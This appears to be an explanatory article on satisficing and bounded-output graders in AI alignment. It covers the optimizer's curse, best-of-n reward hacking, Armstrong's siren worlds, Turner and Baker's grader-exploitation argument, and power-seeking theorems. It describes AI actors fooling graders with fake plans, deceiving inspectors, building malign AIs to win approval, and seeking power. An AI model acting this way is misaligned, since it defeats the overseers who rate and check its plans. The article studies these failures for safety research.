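# Satisficing and bounded-output graders in AI alignment

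## Plans, graders and the good-enough rule

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, *satisficing* means carrying out any plan whose rating reaches a fixed threshold, instead of looking for the highest-rated plan. A related proposal, the *bounded-output grader*, rates plans on a scale with a ceiling (from 0 to 1, say), so that many plans can share the top mark. Both are proposed because ratings contain mistakes, and a system that always takes the top-rated plan tends to choose one whose rating is mistakenly high. Satisficing works if nearly all the plans that reach the threshold are fine, but if most of them are harmful, the system will probably still carry out a harmful one.

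### The actor and the grader

The design combines an *actor*, which searches for plans, and a *grader*, which gives each plan a number. A plan is a sequence of actions that the system could carry out. The stock example is an AI asked for plans to produce diamonds, because diamonds are a simple goal. The actor might propose buying a mine, building a factory that presses carbon, or first spending two years on a better press. The grader predicts the consequences of each plan and returns the number of diamonds it expects. The grader can be a panel of people, a neural network trained on their judgments, or a formula that maps a plan to a number.

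*Maximising* means executing the highest-rated plan found. If G(p) is the rating of plan p, the system picks the p with the largest G(p), written argmax G(p). Considering one more plan seems harmless, because the system can ignore it if it scores lower than the best plan so far.

But each extra plan is also another chance to find one that the grader overrates. A plan to make convincing glass copies might score very well with a grader that can't tell glass from diamond. This is *grader exploitation*, in which a bad plan gets a high rating because of a fault in the grader. Critics of the design argue that an actor built to obtain high ratings will look for such faults deliberately, but it can also find overrated plans by chance.

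### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that three plans would each yield exactly 100 diamonds, and that the grader's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the estimates are 94, 103 and 112, the system picks the plan rated 112 and gets 100 diamonds. Because the plans are equally good, the system always picks the one with the highest error, so the winning estimate is usually too high even though the grader has no bias towards any plan.

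Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, assume that all the options are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. In the diamond case, the highest of ten estimates averages about 115 diamonds, but the chosen plan yields 100. The gap keeps growing as options are added, though more slowly. The same calculation gives about 2.5 standard deviations for a hundred options and 3.2 for a thousand.

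The general proof is short. Write *e* for an estimate and *v* for a true value. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than *b*, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero. So the average overestimate for the chosen option can't be below zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which option is chosen.

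The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced the paper's figures for this case to a faulty simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07. Errors that the options share also do less damage. If a grader overrates every plan by 20 diamonds, its forecasts are wrong but its ranking is unchanged, because only errors that differ between plans can affect the choice.

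According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, selection makes the naive estimate too optimistic, but the decision to pick the highest estimate may still be perfectly sound. The corrected figures fit this view. When the options are one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate finds the truly best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random guess. A decision-maker who knows about the curse could discount the forecast and keep maximising.

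The safety worry arises when the grader's errors are no longer small and similar across plans. Suppose the ordinary plans are as before, each worth 100 diamonds and rated with an error of about 10, but one plan in a thousand triggers a fault in the grader and is rated 1,000 while producing nothing. A system that looks at ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance rises to 63% at a thousand plans, and at ten thousand it is practically certain. Whenever a maximising system finds such a plan, it executes it. More search therefore makes the expected outcome worse, and discounting the forecast afterwards doesn't recover the lost diamonds.

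Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat high estimates with scepticism from the start. The decision-maker writes down how good options usually are and how noisy the estimates are, uses Bayes' rule to correct each estimate, and picks the option with the highest corrected value. If those inputs are right, the optimizer's curse disappears. A rating of 1,000 would mostly be evidence of error if plans usually yield about 100. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. Finding them seems to be the hard part when nobody has mapped the grader's faults, which is one reason to consider a rule that doesn't require the highest rating.

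### Simon's reason and the safety reason

The word *satisficing* comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day assumed an agent who knows every option, attaches a value to every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do or could carry out such computations in any complicated situation. He proposed a cruder scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept any offer of at least $15,000. Simon introduced the term a year later, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), which summarizes his basic model in three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and adjust the level if none turns up for long enough.

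Simon's chess example shows how much work satisficing saves. From the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow something like 10^24 lines of play. Simon tried the method on two positions, looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics entry *Herbert Alexander Simon* gives the usual summary of Simon's reason for satisficing, which is that information about the alternatives is costly. Simon went a bit further, claiming that people generally don't know what more search would cost either, so they can't work out the ideal time to stop. A threshold also emerges in a recent model where the costs are known. In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026) study a searcher who has a limited number of periods and keeps the first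 strategy whose reward reaches a set level. They prove that the best level is above the average reward but finite. With 100 periods and normally distributed rewards, it is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and it rises with the number of periods.

In that model, a reward of 3 really is better than a reward of 2. Likewise, a seller offered both $16,000 and $25,000 for the house should take the $25,000. Simon recommends stopping early because finding the best option is too much work. The safety reason for stopping early is that the highest rating is suspect, even when it is easy to find. If search took no work, Simon's case for the threshold would mostly disappear, but the safety case would get stronger, because a wider search turns up more of the grader's faults.

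The safety version also differs from Simon's in needing a fixed threshold. Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. But a capable actor might get high ratings very easily, and a threshold that rose in response would gradually move it back towards maximising.

A fixed threshold limits the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. Suppose again that all plans are equally good and the rating errors are normal, and that the system executes the first plan rated at least one standard deviation above the true value. The average overestimate is then about 1.5 standard deviations, nearly the same as when the system picks the best of ten. But with the threshold, the overestimate does not grow as more plans become available.

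### Three rules that share a name

Alignment writers use "satisficing" for at least three different rules, and arguments about one often don't carry over to the others.

- A threshold on the rating: the system executes a plan if the grader's number is high enough.
- A threshold on expected utility: the agent accepts a plan if the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is high enough. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion, defines a satisficer along these lines, as an agent that aims for a set level of utility.
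- A utility function that stops rising: the agent gains nothing from diamonds beyond the hundredth, say, but still picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

The rules give different results for four invented plans. The last two columns use the correct probabilities, and the capped utility is 0.01 per diamond for the first 100 diamonds.

| Plan | What would happen | Grader's rating | Expected diamonds | Expected capped utility |
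|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% chance of 100 diamonds, otherwise none | 0.96 | 95 | 0.95 |
| B | 99.9% chance of 100 diamonds, otherwise none | 0.97 | 99.9 | 0.999 |
| C | 50% chance of 1,000 diamonds, otherwise none | 0.90 | 500 | 0.50 |
| D | Glass copies that fool the grader | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A rating threshold of 0.95 accepts A, B and the glass, while a threshold of 90 expected diamonds accepts A, B and the gamble. The capped utility function selects only B, because the agent is still maximising and B's extra 4.9 percentage points of certainty give it a higher expected utility. Artinger and colleagues describe the same equivalence in economics, where minimising the chance of bankruptcy amounts to maximising a utility function with a single step.

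The first two rules are less distinct than the table suggests. In a real system, something has to estimate the expected number of diamonds, and if that estimate is wrong about the glass, plan D also passes the threshold on expected diamonds. The dispute over graders is about the threshold on ratings, where the whole problem is that ratings can be wrong. From here on, "satisficing" means using the threshold on ratings unless stated otherwise.

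### Picking from the passing set

The *passing set* is the set of all plans rated at or above the threshold. Under the threshold rule, any of these plans is acceptable, so the rule doesn't determine which one the system executes. Simon noticed that his procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. He described two ways to choose when there are several. In the main text, the chooser examines options one after another and takes the first satisfactory one. In the appendix, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day and, if several offers exceed it, takes the highest.

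How an actor chooses among passing options matters little when people sell houses, but it can determine whether an AI system with a faulty grader picks a harmful plan. If ten plans pass and two of them are harmful, a draw with equal chances picks a harmful plan 20% of the time. If the actor takes the first passing plan it finds, the probability depends on the order in which it searches, and Simon remarked that no theory predicts that order for chess players. If the actor tries quick, simple plans first and the harmful ones are quick and simple, the probability could be close to 100%. If it always chooses the passing plan that needs the fewest resources, the probability is either 0 or 100%, depending on whether that plan is harmful. The *harmful share*, the probability that a plan chosen from the passing set is harmful, therefore depends on both the set and the rule for choosing from it.

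Even choosing a plan "at random" requires specifying how likely each plan is to be chosen. If the passing set contains 100 slightly different versions of a good idea and 900 of a harmful one, choosing each version with equal probability gives a 90% chance of a harmful plan. Choosing plans as often as a particular actor would propose them could give almost any other percentage.

Some preferences among passing plans cancel the effect of the threshold. Choosing the highest-rated one, as Simon's house seller does with his offers, is maximising again. Ben-Haim's proposed answer to the optimizer's curse can have the same effect less obviously. It sets a required value, then chooses the option whose estimate could be most wrong before the outcome fell short of that value. An option's tolerance for error is its estimate minus the required value, divided by the typical size of the error in that estimate.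 If typical errors are similar across options, the option with the highest estimate has the greatest tolerance, so the rule differs from maximising only when someone knows which estimates are less reliable.

If a bounded-output grader's passing threshold is its maximum rating, the actor can't favor the highest-rated passing plan, because all passing plans have the same rating. The actor must still choose among them. If the designers don't specify how, its search order or an incidental preference, such as one for speed or low resource use, will determine the choice.

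## The case for accepting a good-enough plan

Supporters of satisficing accept that the grader will make mistakes, but argue that a system can use faulty ratings fairly safely if harmful plans are rare among those the actor proposes. A maximising system that searches long enough will still find and execute a rare harmful plan with a top rating, but a system that accepts the first plan above the threshold will probably find a good one long before that.

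### Why the highest ratings are the most suspect

A rating is the plan's true value plus the grader's error. Suppose no real plan could yield more than 150 diamonds, but the grader wrongly predicts 1,000 for some plans. A plan rated 120 may well be as good as it looks, while a plan rated 1,000 is overrated by at least 850. A maximising system that has a plan rated 140 will keep looking for a higher rating, and only error can produce one above 150. Above that level, the system is in effect searching for the grader's largest error, even if nobody designed it to do so.

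A threshold of 120 lets the search end while a plan's rating can still reflect its real quality. It can also remove the incentive to replace an honest plan with a fake. An actor rewarded in proportion to the rating gains a lot by switching from an honest plan rated 140 to a fake rated 1,000. If designers reward it only for passing, it gains nothing from the switch because both plans pass. A cap on the grader's scale has a similar effect. However, the actor still gains from reaching the threshold, so it may propose a fake if fakes are easier to find than good plans.

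### The first passing plan and the best of n

Suppose the actor draws plans independently from a fixed distribution. One plan in 10,000 is good and passes the threshold. One in 1,000,000 is harmful and gets a higher rating than any good plan. The rest fall below the threshold.

If the system executes the first passing plan, the chance that this plan is harmful is 1 in 101, or about 1%, because there are 100 good passing plans for every harmful one. On average, the system examines about 9,900 plans before one passes, but the risk is the same if it has to examine 50,000. A faster computer finds a passing plan sooner without changing that risk.

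The alternative, *best of n*, examines n plans and executes the highest-rated one. It goes wrong if even one of the n plans is harmful, which has probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

The table gives the results when each system may examine at most n plans and does nothing if none passes.

| Limit on plans examined (n) | No plan passes | First passing plan is executed and harmful | Best of n is harmful |
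|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0% | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

A maximising system could also limit its search. In this example the best limit is about 46,000 plans, which gives a good plan 94.5% of the time, a harmful one 4.5% of the time and no plan 1% of the time. The first-passing rule with no limit gives a good plan 99% of the time. It also requires designers to know less, because calculating the maximiser's best limit depends on how common good and harmful plans are.

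### What happens when real systems take the best of n

Developers use best of n with language models. The model writes n answers to a question, a grader called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, for several reward models. As n grows, performance first improves, then gets worse. In the worked example, the chance of a good plan also rises, up to about 46,000 plans, and then falls.

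True quality doesn't always decline as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the paper, the "hacking threshold" is the turning point in the rise-and-fall case. It is a limit on how strongly the system selects, not a rating that a plan has to reach, so it corresponds to the 46,000 plans in the example. According to the paper, finding the best setting is tractable when there is a single turning point. A designer still needs some measure of true quality to recognise that point, and this may be hard to get for plans with large or delayed consequences.

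These results support the complaint about maximising, but they don't show that a threshold is the best response. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score, which lowers the scores of answers unfamiliar to the reward model, and then picks the answer with the highest corrected score. In the paper's GSM8K experiment, performance kept improving as n grew. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this method corrects the ratings and keeps maximising. It should work well when scoring errors occur on answers that look unfamiliar, and less well when a harmful plan looks ordinary.

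Weakening the preference for high scores can also help only a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots, and finds that a larger n increasingly favours candidate actions with over-optimistic scores. The researchers tried "soft" best of n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. They fixed n at 75 and compared four degrees of softness with ordinary best of n, running 60 cases ten times each. No setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of grader error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest. Soft selection still favours the top scores, so it keeps some of the preference that a threshold is supposed to remove.

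### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The argument for limited search predates these experiments. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) makes it about plans for the whole future. In his thought experiment, people have restricted a malicious superintelligent AI to designing future worlds. The AI presents each design with the steps that would bring it about. If the human inspectors approve a design, those steps produce exactly that world, so the AI can do harm only through its choice of designs.

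Such an AI would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, a future that inspectors find irresistible but that conceals enormous suffering. The inspectors can use their values, follow-up questions and any clever tests they think of, but all their tests together are far simpler than a universe, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things. Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will eventually find it, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

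A siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it, which might make such worlds rarer than good ones near the top of the ranking. Armstrong thinks good worlds may still not be the majority there, because *marketing worlds* also rank highly. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspectors, and the harm is an unintended side effect of putting appearance first. In the comments he describes two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale that both know. One has independent, happy people, and the other has humanlike puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher, since happy people don't devote themselves to showing an observer that they are happy. Extra checks don't solve the problem, because the highest-ranked worlds will then be the ones that are best at passing those checks too.

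Armstrong's main remedy is to define an acceptable world, for example as one that people would judge to be really great, and pick at random among the worlds that qualify. He expects this to go well because siren and marketing worlds meet very specific criteria, so ordinary acceptable worlds should far outnumber them. When a commenter argued that a siren world would be more complicated than a good one, Armstrong agreed that siren worlds were rare but said they were dangerous because they scored highly.

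Armstrong also considers ranking a small random sample of worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren, but it is also unlikely to be any good. He guesses that finding good worlds would take a sample of at least a trillion. A commenter called Lumifer proposed taking the first acceptable world instead. Armstrong added the suggestion to his post and said it was better than his own version.

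Armstrong also suggests considering only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 AIs to switch on. That gives 2^25, or about 34 million, possible futures. He thinks these are much more likely to include an acceptable world than 34 million random ones, because people chose decisions that matter. His condition is that none of the AIs is itself optimising to pass the inspection. A commenter showed that this condition could easily fail. Suppose one decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and the money lets the company build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI has a reason to make its future look attractive, because it will exist only if the inspectors approve that future. Even a short list of ordinary decisions could therefore include a future optimised to fool the inspectors.

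### How much search is safe

In the comments, Armstrong illustrates his position with one acceptable world in 10^100 and one siren or marketing world in 10^120. He suggests examining 10^101 or 10^102 random worlds and taking the highest-ranked. These probabilities follow from his figures:

| Worlds examined | At least one is acceptable | At least one is a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 10% | 1 in 10^21 |
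| 10^100 | 63% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^101 | over 99.9% | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^102 | practically certain | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^118 | practically certain | 1% |
| 10^120 | practically certain | 63% |
| 10^121 | practically certain | over 99.9% |

Any number of worlds from about 10^101 to 10^118 is therefore safe by ordinary standards, and his suggestion is near the cautious end of that range. The numbers are invented, and the range is this wide only because acceptable worlds are 10^20 times as common as dangerous ones.

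There is no comparable range in the earlier example, where good plans outnumber harmful ones by only 100 to 1. Let g be the fraction of proposed plans that are good and pass, and h the fraction that are harmful and outrank them. The system must examine about 4.6/g plans to have a 99% chance of finding a good one, but it can examine only about 0.01/h to keep the chance of meeting a harmful one below 1%. It can do both only if g is at least about 460 times h. The first-passing rule keeps its risk at 1% if g is 99 times h, however many plans it examines.

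One commenter objected that limiting the search couldn't change the odds, because a small random sample contains sirens and acceptable worlds in the same expected proportion as a large one. That is correct if the system picks the first acceptable world or draws one at random. Armstrong replied that he meant a system that picks the top-ranked world. A single siren then outranks any number of acceptable worlds, so the system picks a siren whenever the sample contains one.

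### Does a lower standard make the result better?

The same commenter's more serious objection was that even if the highest-rated world isn't truly the best, it isn't necessarily worse than a random world with a lower rating. Lowering the required rating doesn't by itself improve whatever the rating leaves out, because it lets in worlds with more true value as well as worlds with less. If the rating is the best available estimate of true value, the top-rated world should still be the best bet.

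Armstrong conceded this and said he had therefore given separate reasons to expect marketing worlds to be bad. His main reason is that resources are limited, so effort spent on B is often taken from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

The worked example depends on this point too, because it assumed that harmful plans get higher ratings than all the good ones. If the ratings of harmful plans were scattered randomly among those of the good passing plans, the highest-rated of a million plans would be harmful about 1% of the time, the same as the first passing plan. Maximising is worse than satisficing only if harmful plans are over-represented among the highest-rated plans.

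Another commenter doubted that they would be, arguing that many good things come together. Optimising a car for speed and efficiency also makes it aerodynamic, and a society with excellent education, equality and freedom might likewise turn out well in ways that nobody specified. Armstrong answers that a marketing world is optimised for the inspectors' approval, which is easier to get with complete control over the inhabitants. If real freedom looks less convincing than staged freedom, the highest-ranked world will have staged freedom. The car example seems right for a grader that measures the car's real speed, but much less reassuring for one that judges the car from a sales brochure.

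Paul Christiano, whose work had inspired the siren world idea, asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, but an excellent evaluation would mean that someone had essentially solved how to align an AI with human values. Satisficing is most attractive when the actor is very capable and the grader isn't good enough to trust with the final choice.

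Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether he still saw siren worlds as a reason to avoid optimisation, since his newer writing seemed to favour optimising with a careful model of one's uncertainty and preferences. Armstrong largely agreed with this reading, but said some pressure against optimisation might still be useful for problems the model missed. This is a more modest case for satisficing, as protection against errors that designers don't know about.

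### Where the plans come from

The calculations so far treat the actor as a neutral source of plans. A commenter asked why a malicious AI wouldn't offer mostly harmful worlds. A random choice among the acceptable ones would then be no safer than taking the best. Armstrong agreed, and added that satisficing would probably be worse than maximising. He didn't explain why, but a lower standard presumably leaves a malicious designer more room for harm. The threshold limits the damage from harmful plans that turn up occasionally, but can do very little about an actor that produces them on purpose.

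Harmful plans could also be common without malice. Another commenter pointed out that an AI whose designers got its values nearly right might create a world that looks as good as a siren world and is just as bad. Since it is easier to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right, such worlds could be more common than good ones, in which case satisficing would fail. Armstrong replied only, "Interesting thought there...". The objection is strong because a botched attempt at a good plan shares most of the features that earn the good plan its rating.

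In the worked example, suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a botched attempt that passes, while good plans remain at one in 10,000. The first passing plan is then harmful about 91% of the time. Stopping early doesn't help, because the system will usually find a botched plan before a good one. The case for satisficing therefore assumes that good passing plans greatly outnumber harmful ones among the plans the actor actually proposes, and critics of the proposal think the opposite.

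## The case that most passing plans are dangerous

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that a system built to find highly rated plans will end up exploiting its grader, and that a threshold probably won't prevent this. They suspect that many bad plans would get the top mark too.

### An actor that cares only about its rating

Turner and Baker illustrate their objection with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can give him those values directly, or she can make him care only about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. While the boy is less clever than his mother, the two methods have much the same result. As he gets cleverer, a boy who cares only about ratings will notice that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans which keep him near the teacher get slightly better ratings. Later he may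 discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would earn a rating of 10 million from his model of his mother, when ordinary good plans get 8 or 9. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for that plan.

The boy exploits the model of his mother that he uses to choose plans, without tampering with his mother herself. An AI could do the same with a formula that exists only inside its own planning. Turner and Baker object to systems whose main or only aim is a high rating, not to every use of ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader of sorts, but he cares about the day rather than the rating.

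Turner and Baker don't expect better graders to solve the problem. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Simpler goals don't seem to help either. A superintelligent actor with the whole real world to plan in could fool a grader that judges plans for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, so they blame the actor-grader design rather than the difficulty of the goal.

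Those estimates are about whether the grader has faults that a clever actor could find. The case against satisficing also depends on how many passing plans exploit those faults.

### Two short replies to satisficing

Turner and Baker discuss satisficing as one of several possible ways to rescue the design. They reply that a system that picks at random, with equal probability, from the plans above a high diamond threshold might still tend to build malign superintelligences.

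They later conceded, in a reply about bounded-output graders, that if the rating can't exceed 1, some plans that are actually good may well get the full 1. This is an advantage of a cap, because a very high threshold on an open-ended scale could exclude every good plan. But the cap also lowers the blackboard plan's rating from 10 million to 1, so that plan ties with the good ones.

Turner and Baker then ask whether many bad plans would also get the top mark, and answer "I think so". They give no proof or estimate, and the closest they come to an argument is a footnote about the boy.

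### Counting the ways to fill in a plan

By this point in the story, the boy is superintelligent and wants the highest rating his model of his mother can produce. He could persuade the model himself with a brilliant argument, or he could plan to write a short program that builds another superintelligence. The program would tell the new AI that it exists only in a hypothetical future, which will become real if it convinces the mother to give the plan the highest possible rating. Some superintelligences would go along with this and succeed. The boy would then carry out the top-rated plan, and the new AI would kill everyone.

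Turner and Baker claim that if the program takes fewer actions than the argument, far more plans will contain the program. Suppose every plan has T steps, with k possible actions at each step, so that there are k^T plans in total. A scheme that requires particular actions at L of those steps leaves the other T − L steps open. The number of plans that carry it out is therefore

k^(T − L).

If each step has k possible actions, a scheme that fixes m fewer steps has k^m times as many completions. With ten possible actions per step and 20 fewer fixed steps, that is 10^20 times as many. A boy who chose at random from all the completions in both groups would almost never choose one in which he persuades his mother himself.

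The formula assumes that the plan keeps its top mark whatever the boy does in the open steps. This is plausible once a superintelligence is running, because his actions then hardly matter. It is less plausible for a plan that requires him to leave the machinery alone for the next ten years.

The formula also counts each scheme as a single plan, though it may have many versions. A speech of 20 sentences, each with ten equally good wordings, has 10^20 versions, which is enough to cancel a 20-step disadvantage. Programs have many versions too, so a proper count must include the variants on both sides. Picking uniformly from the passing set is like generating random strings of actions until the grader passes one, so the count should measure how often a random string would carry out each scheme.

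### Where the honest plans fit in

The footnote compares two harmful schemes and includes no honest plans. The comparison therefore shows which kind of harmful plan a random choice would favour, but not what share of passing plans are harmful.

Suppose that each step has ten possible actions, that building the malign superintelligence requires a particular action at 180 steps, and that there is one honest scheme. The share of passing plans that are harmful then depends on how many steps of the honest scheme require a particular action.

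| Steps fixed by the honest scheme | Honest plans for each harmful one | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10^20 | practically 0% |
| 179 | 10 | 9% |
| 180 | 1 | 50% |
| 181 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 200 | 10^−20 | practically 100% |

A difference of a few steps moves the share of passing plans that are harmful close to 0% or 100%. If this kind of counting is right, satisficing is either very safe or nearly always disastrous, depending on whether honest or harmful plans need fewer specific actions.

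Armstrong's argument for satisficing also relied on an estimate of how common dangerous options are, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He expected siren and marketing worlds to be rare because they have to meet very specific criteria, whereas Turner and Baker expect plans that build a malign AI to be common because they have to specify so little. Neither side has measured how common its example is, and both could be right.

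When the goal is ambitious, honest plans may be longer than plans that merely get a good rating. Producing an enormous number of diamonds takes mines, presses, power stations and transport, and a mistake at many of the steps would ruin the result. Launching a program that does the work takes far fewer steps, but an honest plan could also do this, with a program that really does make diamonds. We would then have to compare the length of a program that makes diamonds without hurting anyone with the length of one that merely gets a good rating. The honest program is probably longer if alignment is as hard as many researchers believe, though nobody knows how long either would be.

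For an easy goal, most passing plans may well be honest. To get one diamond, the system could order it from a jeweller. That requires very few specific steps, and the plan's remaining steps could do little to spoil the result. Turner and Baker's reply is about a high threshold and seems weaker for a modest one.

A bad plan also needn't be dangerous. A commenter objected that fooling a grader inside the agent's head seems unrelated to taking dangerous actions. The blackboard plan supports this objection, since the boy who carries it out only scribbles on a blackboard. If most top-rated bad plans were like that, a satisficing AI would usually be useless and only occasionally deadly. Turner answered that open-ended settings are harder to grade because more can happen in them, and because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. That is a good reason to expect more grading errors,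 but it doesn't show how many of the resulting plans would hurt anyone.

Another commenter thought that a careful grader could protect itself. Given 5,000 years to evaluate a plan, he would spend the first 4,999 upgrading himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error code if he still wasn't sure he could safely look at the plan. Turner replied that any such procedure gets hacked unless it is perfectly robust. This is a strong reply if the actor searches for the one plan that gets through. For a satisficer, a grader that rejects most suspicious plans is an improvement, because fewer harmful plans pass. However, if harmful passing plans initially outnumber harmless ones by a factor of 10^20, a grader that lets through only one in a million of the harmful plans still leaves them ahead by a factor of 10^14.

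### Why a satisficer might seek power

Turner had already made a different argument against satisficing in 2021. Other alignment researchers doubted it mainly because a satisficer might build a maximiser as an acceptable way of reaching its goal. Turner argued that a satisficer could be dangerous even if it never built one. A capable AI can reach most of the outcomes open to it only by first gaining power, so an AI that picks an acceptable outcome at random will usually have to gain power to reach it.

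The proof is in a paper on a wide range of decision rules by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their satisficer has a finite set of options, C, and a utility function, u, that gives each option an expected utility. It draws with equal chances from all the options whose expected utility is at least t. For any group of options X within C, the probability that it picks something from X is

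(number of options in X with u ≥ t) ÷ (number of options in C with u ≥ t).

If no option passes, the probability is defined as zero. The threshold is on expected utility, but the formula works equally well if u is a grader's rating of each option, even if those ratings are wrong. The paper also covers a rule that picks uniformly at random among the options tied for the highest utility, which is equivalent to choosing uniformly among the plans with the grader's top mark.

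Turner gives the example of a robot choosing among a cherry, an apple and a banana. The cherry stands for an outcome the robot can reach without power, and the other two for outcomes that require power. Suppose the fruits have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, in any of the six possible orders, and the threshold is 2, so two fruits always pass.

| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Fruits that pass | Chance of cherry | Chance of apple or banana |
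|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | apple, banana | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | apple, banana | 0 | 1 |
| | | | **Average** | **1/3** | **2/3** |

On average, the robot picks the cherry a third of the time and one of the other fruits two thirds of the time. A maximising robot has the same averages, because the cherry has the highest utility in two of the six orderings. So does a robot that picks a fruit at random. Across the six orderings, each fruit has each utility equally often, so any rule that depends only on the utilities must pick each fruit equally often on average.

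The general result depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call *retargetability*. A decision rule is retargetable from one group of options, A, to another, B, if some swap of utilities between options makes the rule favour B whenever it previously favoured A. The maximising robot favours the cherry in two orderings. Swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple turns those two into orderings that favour the apple, and swapping the cherry with the banana gives two more that favour the banana. Each ordering that favours the cherry therefore has two counterparts, one that favours the apple and one that favours the banana.

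If n such swaps all lead to different utility functions, at least n orderings favour B for each one that favours A. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers whenever B contains n copies of A, which roughly means that the options in A can be relabelled in n separate ways to get options in B. The result also holds for maximisers, agents that deliberately pick the worst option, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. They also prove a similar result for any choice that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

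For satisficers, the result can be weaker than it sounds. In the paper's example, Pac-Man ends up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and the satisficing threshold is 3. Averaged over the six orderings, he picks a fruit two thirds of the time. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the orderings strictly favour the fruits, but for the satisficer only two of the six do, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties and no ordering favours the ghost.

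The averages also hide a difference between the two rules when there are many options. Suppose that only one outcome out of 1,000 is reachable without power, and that the threshold lets 500 through. Both a maximiser and a uniform satisficer pick the powerless outcome once in 1,000 on average. But if the designers give that outcome the highest utility, the maximiser picks it every time, while the satisficer picks one of the other 499 passing outcomes 99.8% of the time. By this measure, the satisficer does worse than the maximiser exactly when the designers correctly rank the powerless outcome highest.

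### Random outcomes and random actions

Turner argues that picking a random outcome and then working towards it is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. The distinction answers the objection that the argument proves too much, since a robot that moves its joints at random won't take over anything.

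Suppose an agent has five possible actions at each step. One outcome is close by, and 99 others lie beyond a corridor that takes ten correct actions in a row to cross. An agent that acts at random crosses the corridor about once in 9.8 million (5^10) attempts. An agent that knows how to reach all 100 outcomes and picks one at random crosses it 99% of the time.

A larger example in the paper is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An agent that leaves the first room could end on far more screens after 1,000 steps, because it can collect more items and visit more places. If the agent picks one of the possible final screens at random and then finds a way to reach it, it will almost certainly leave the room. If it pressed buttons at random, it would probably die early on.

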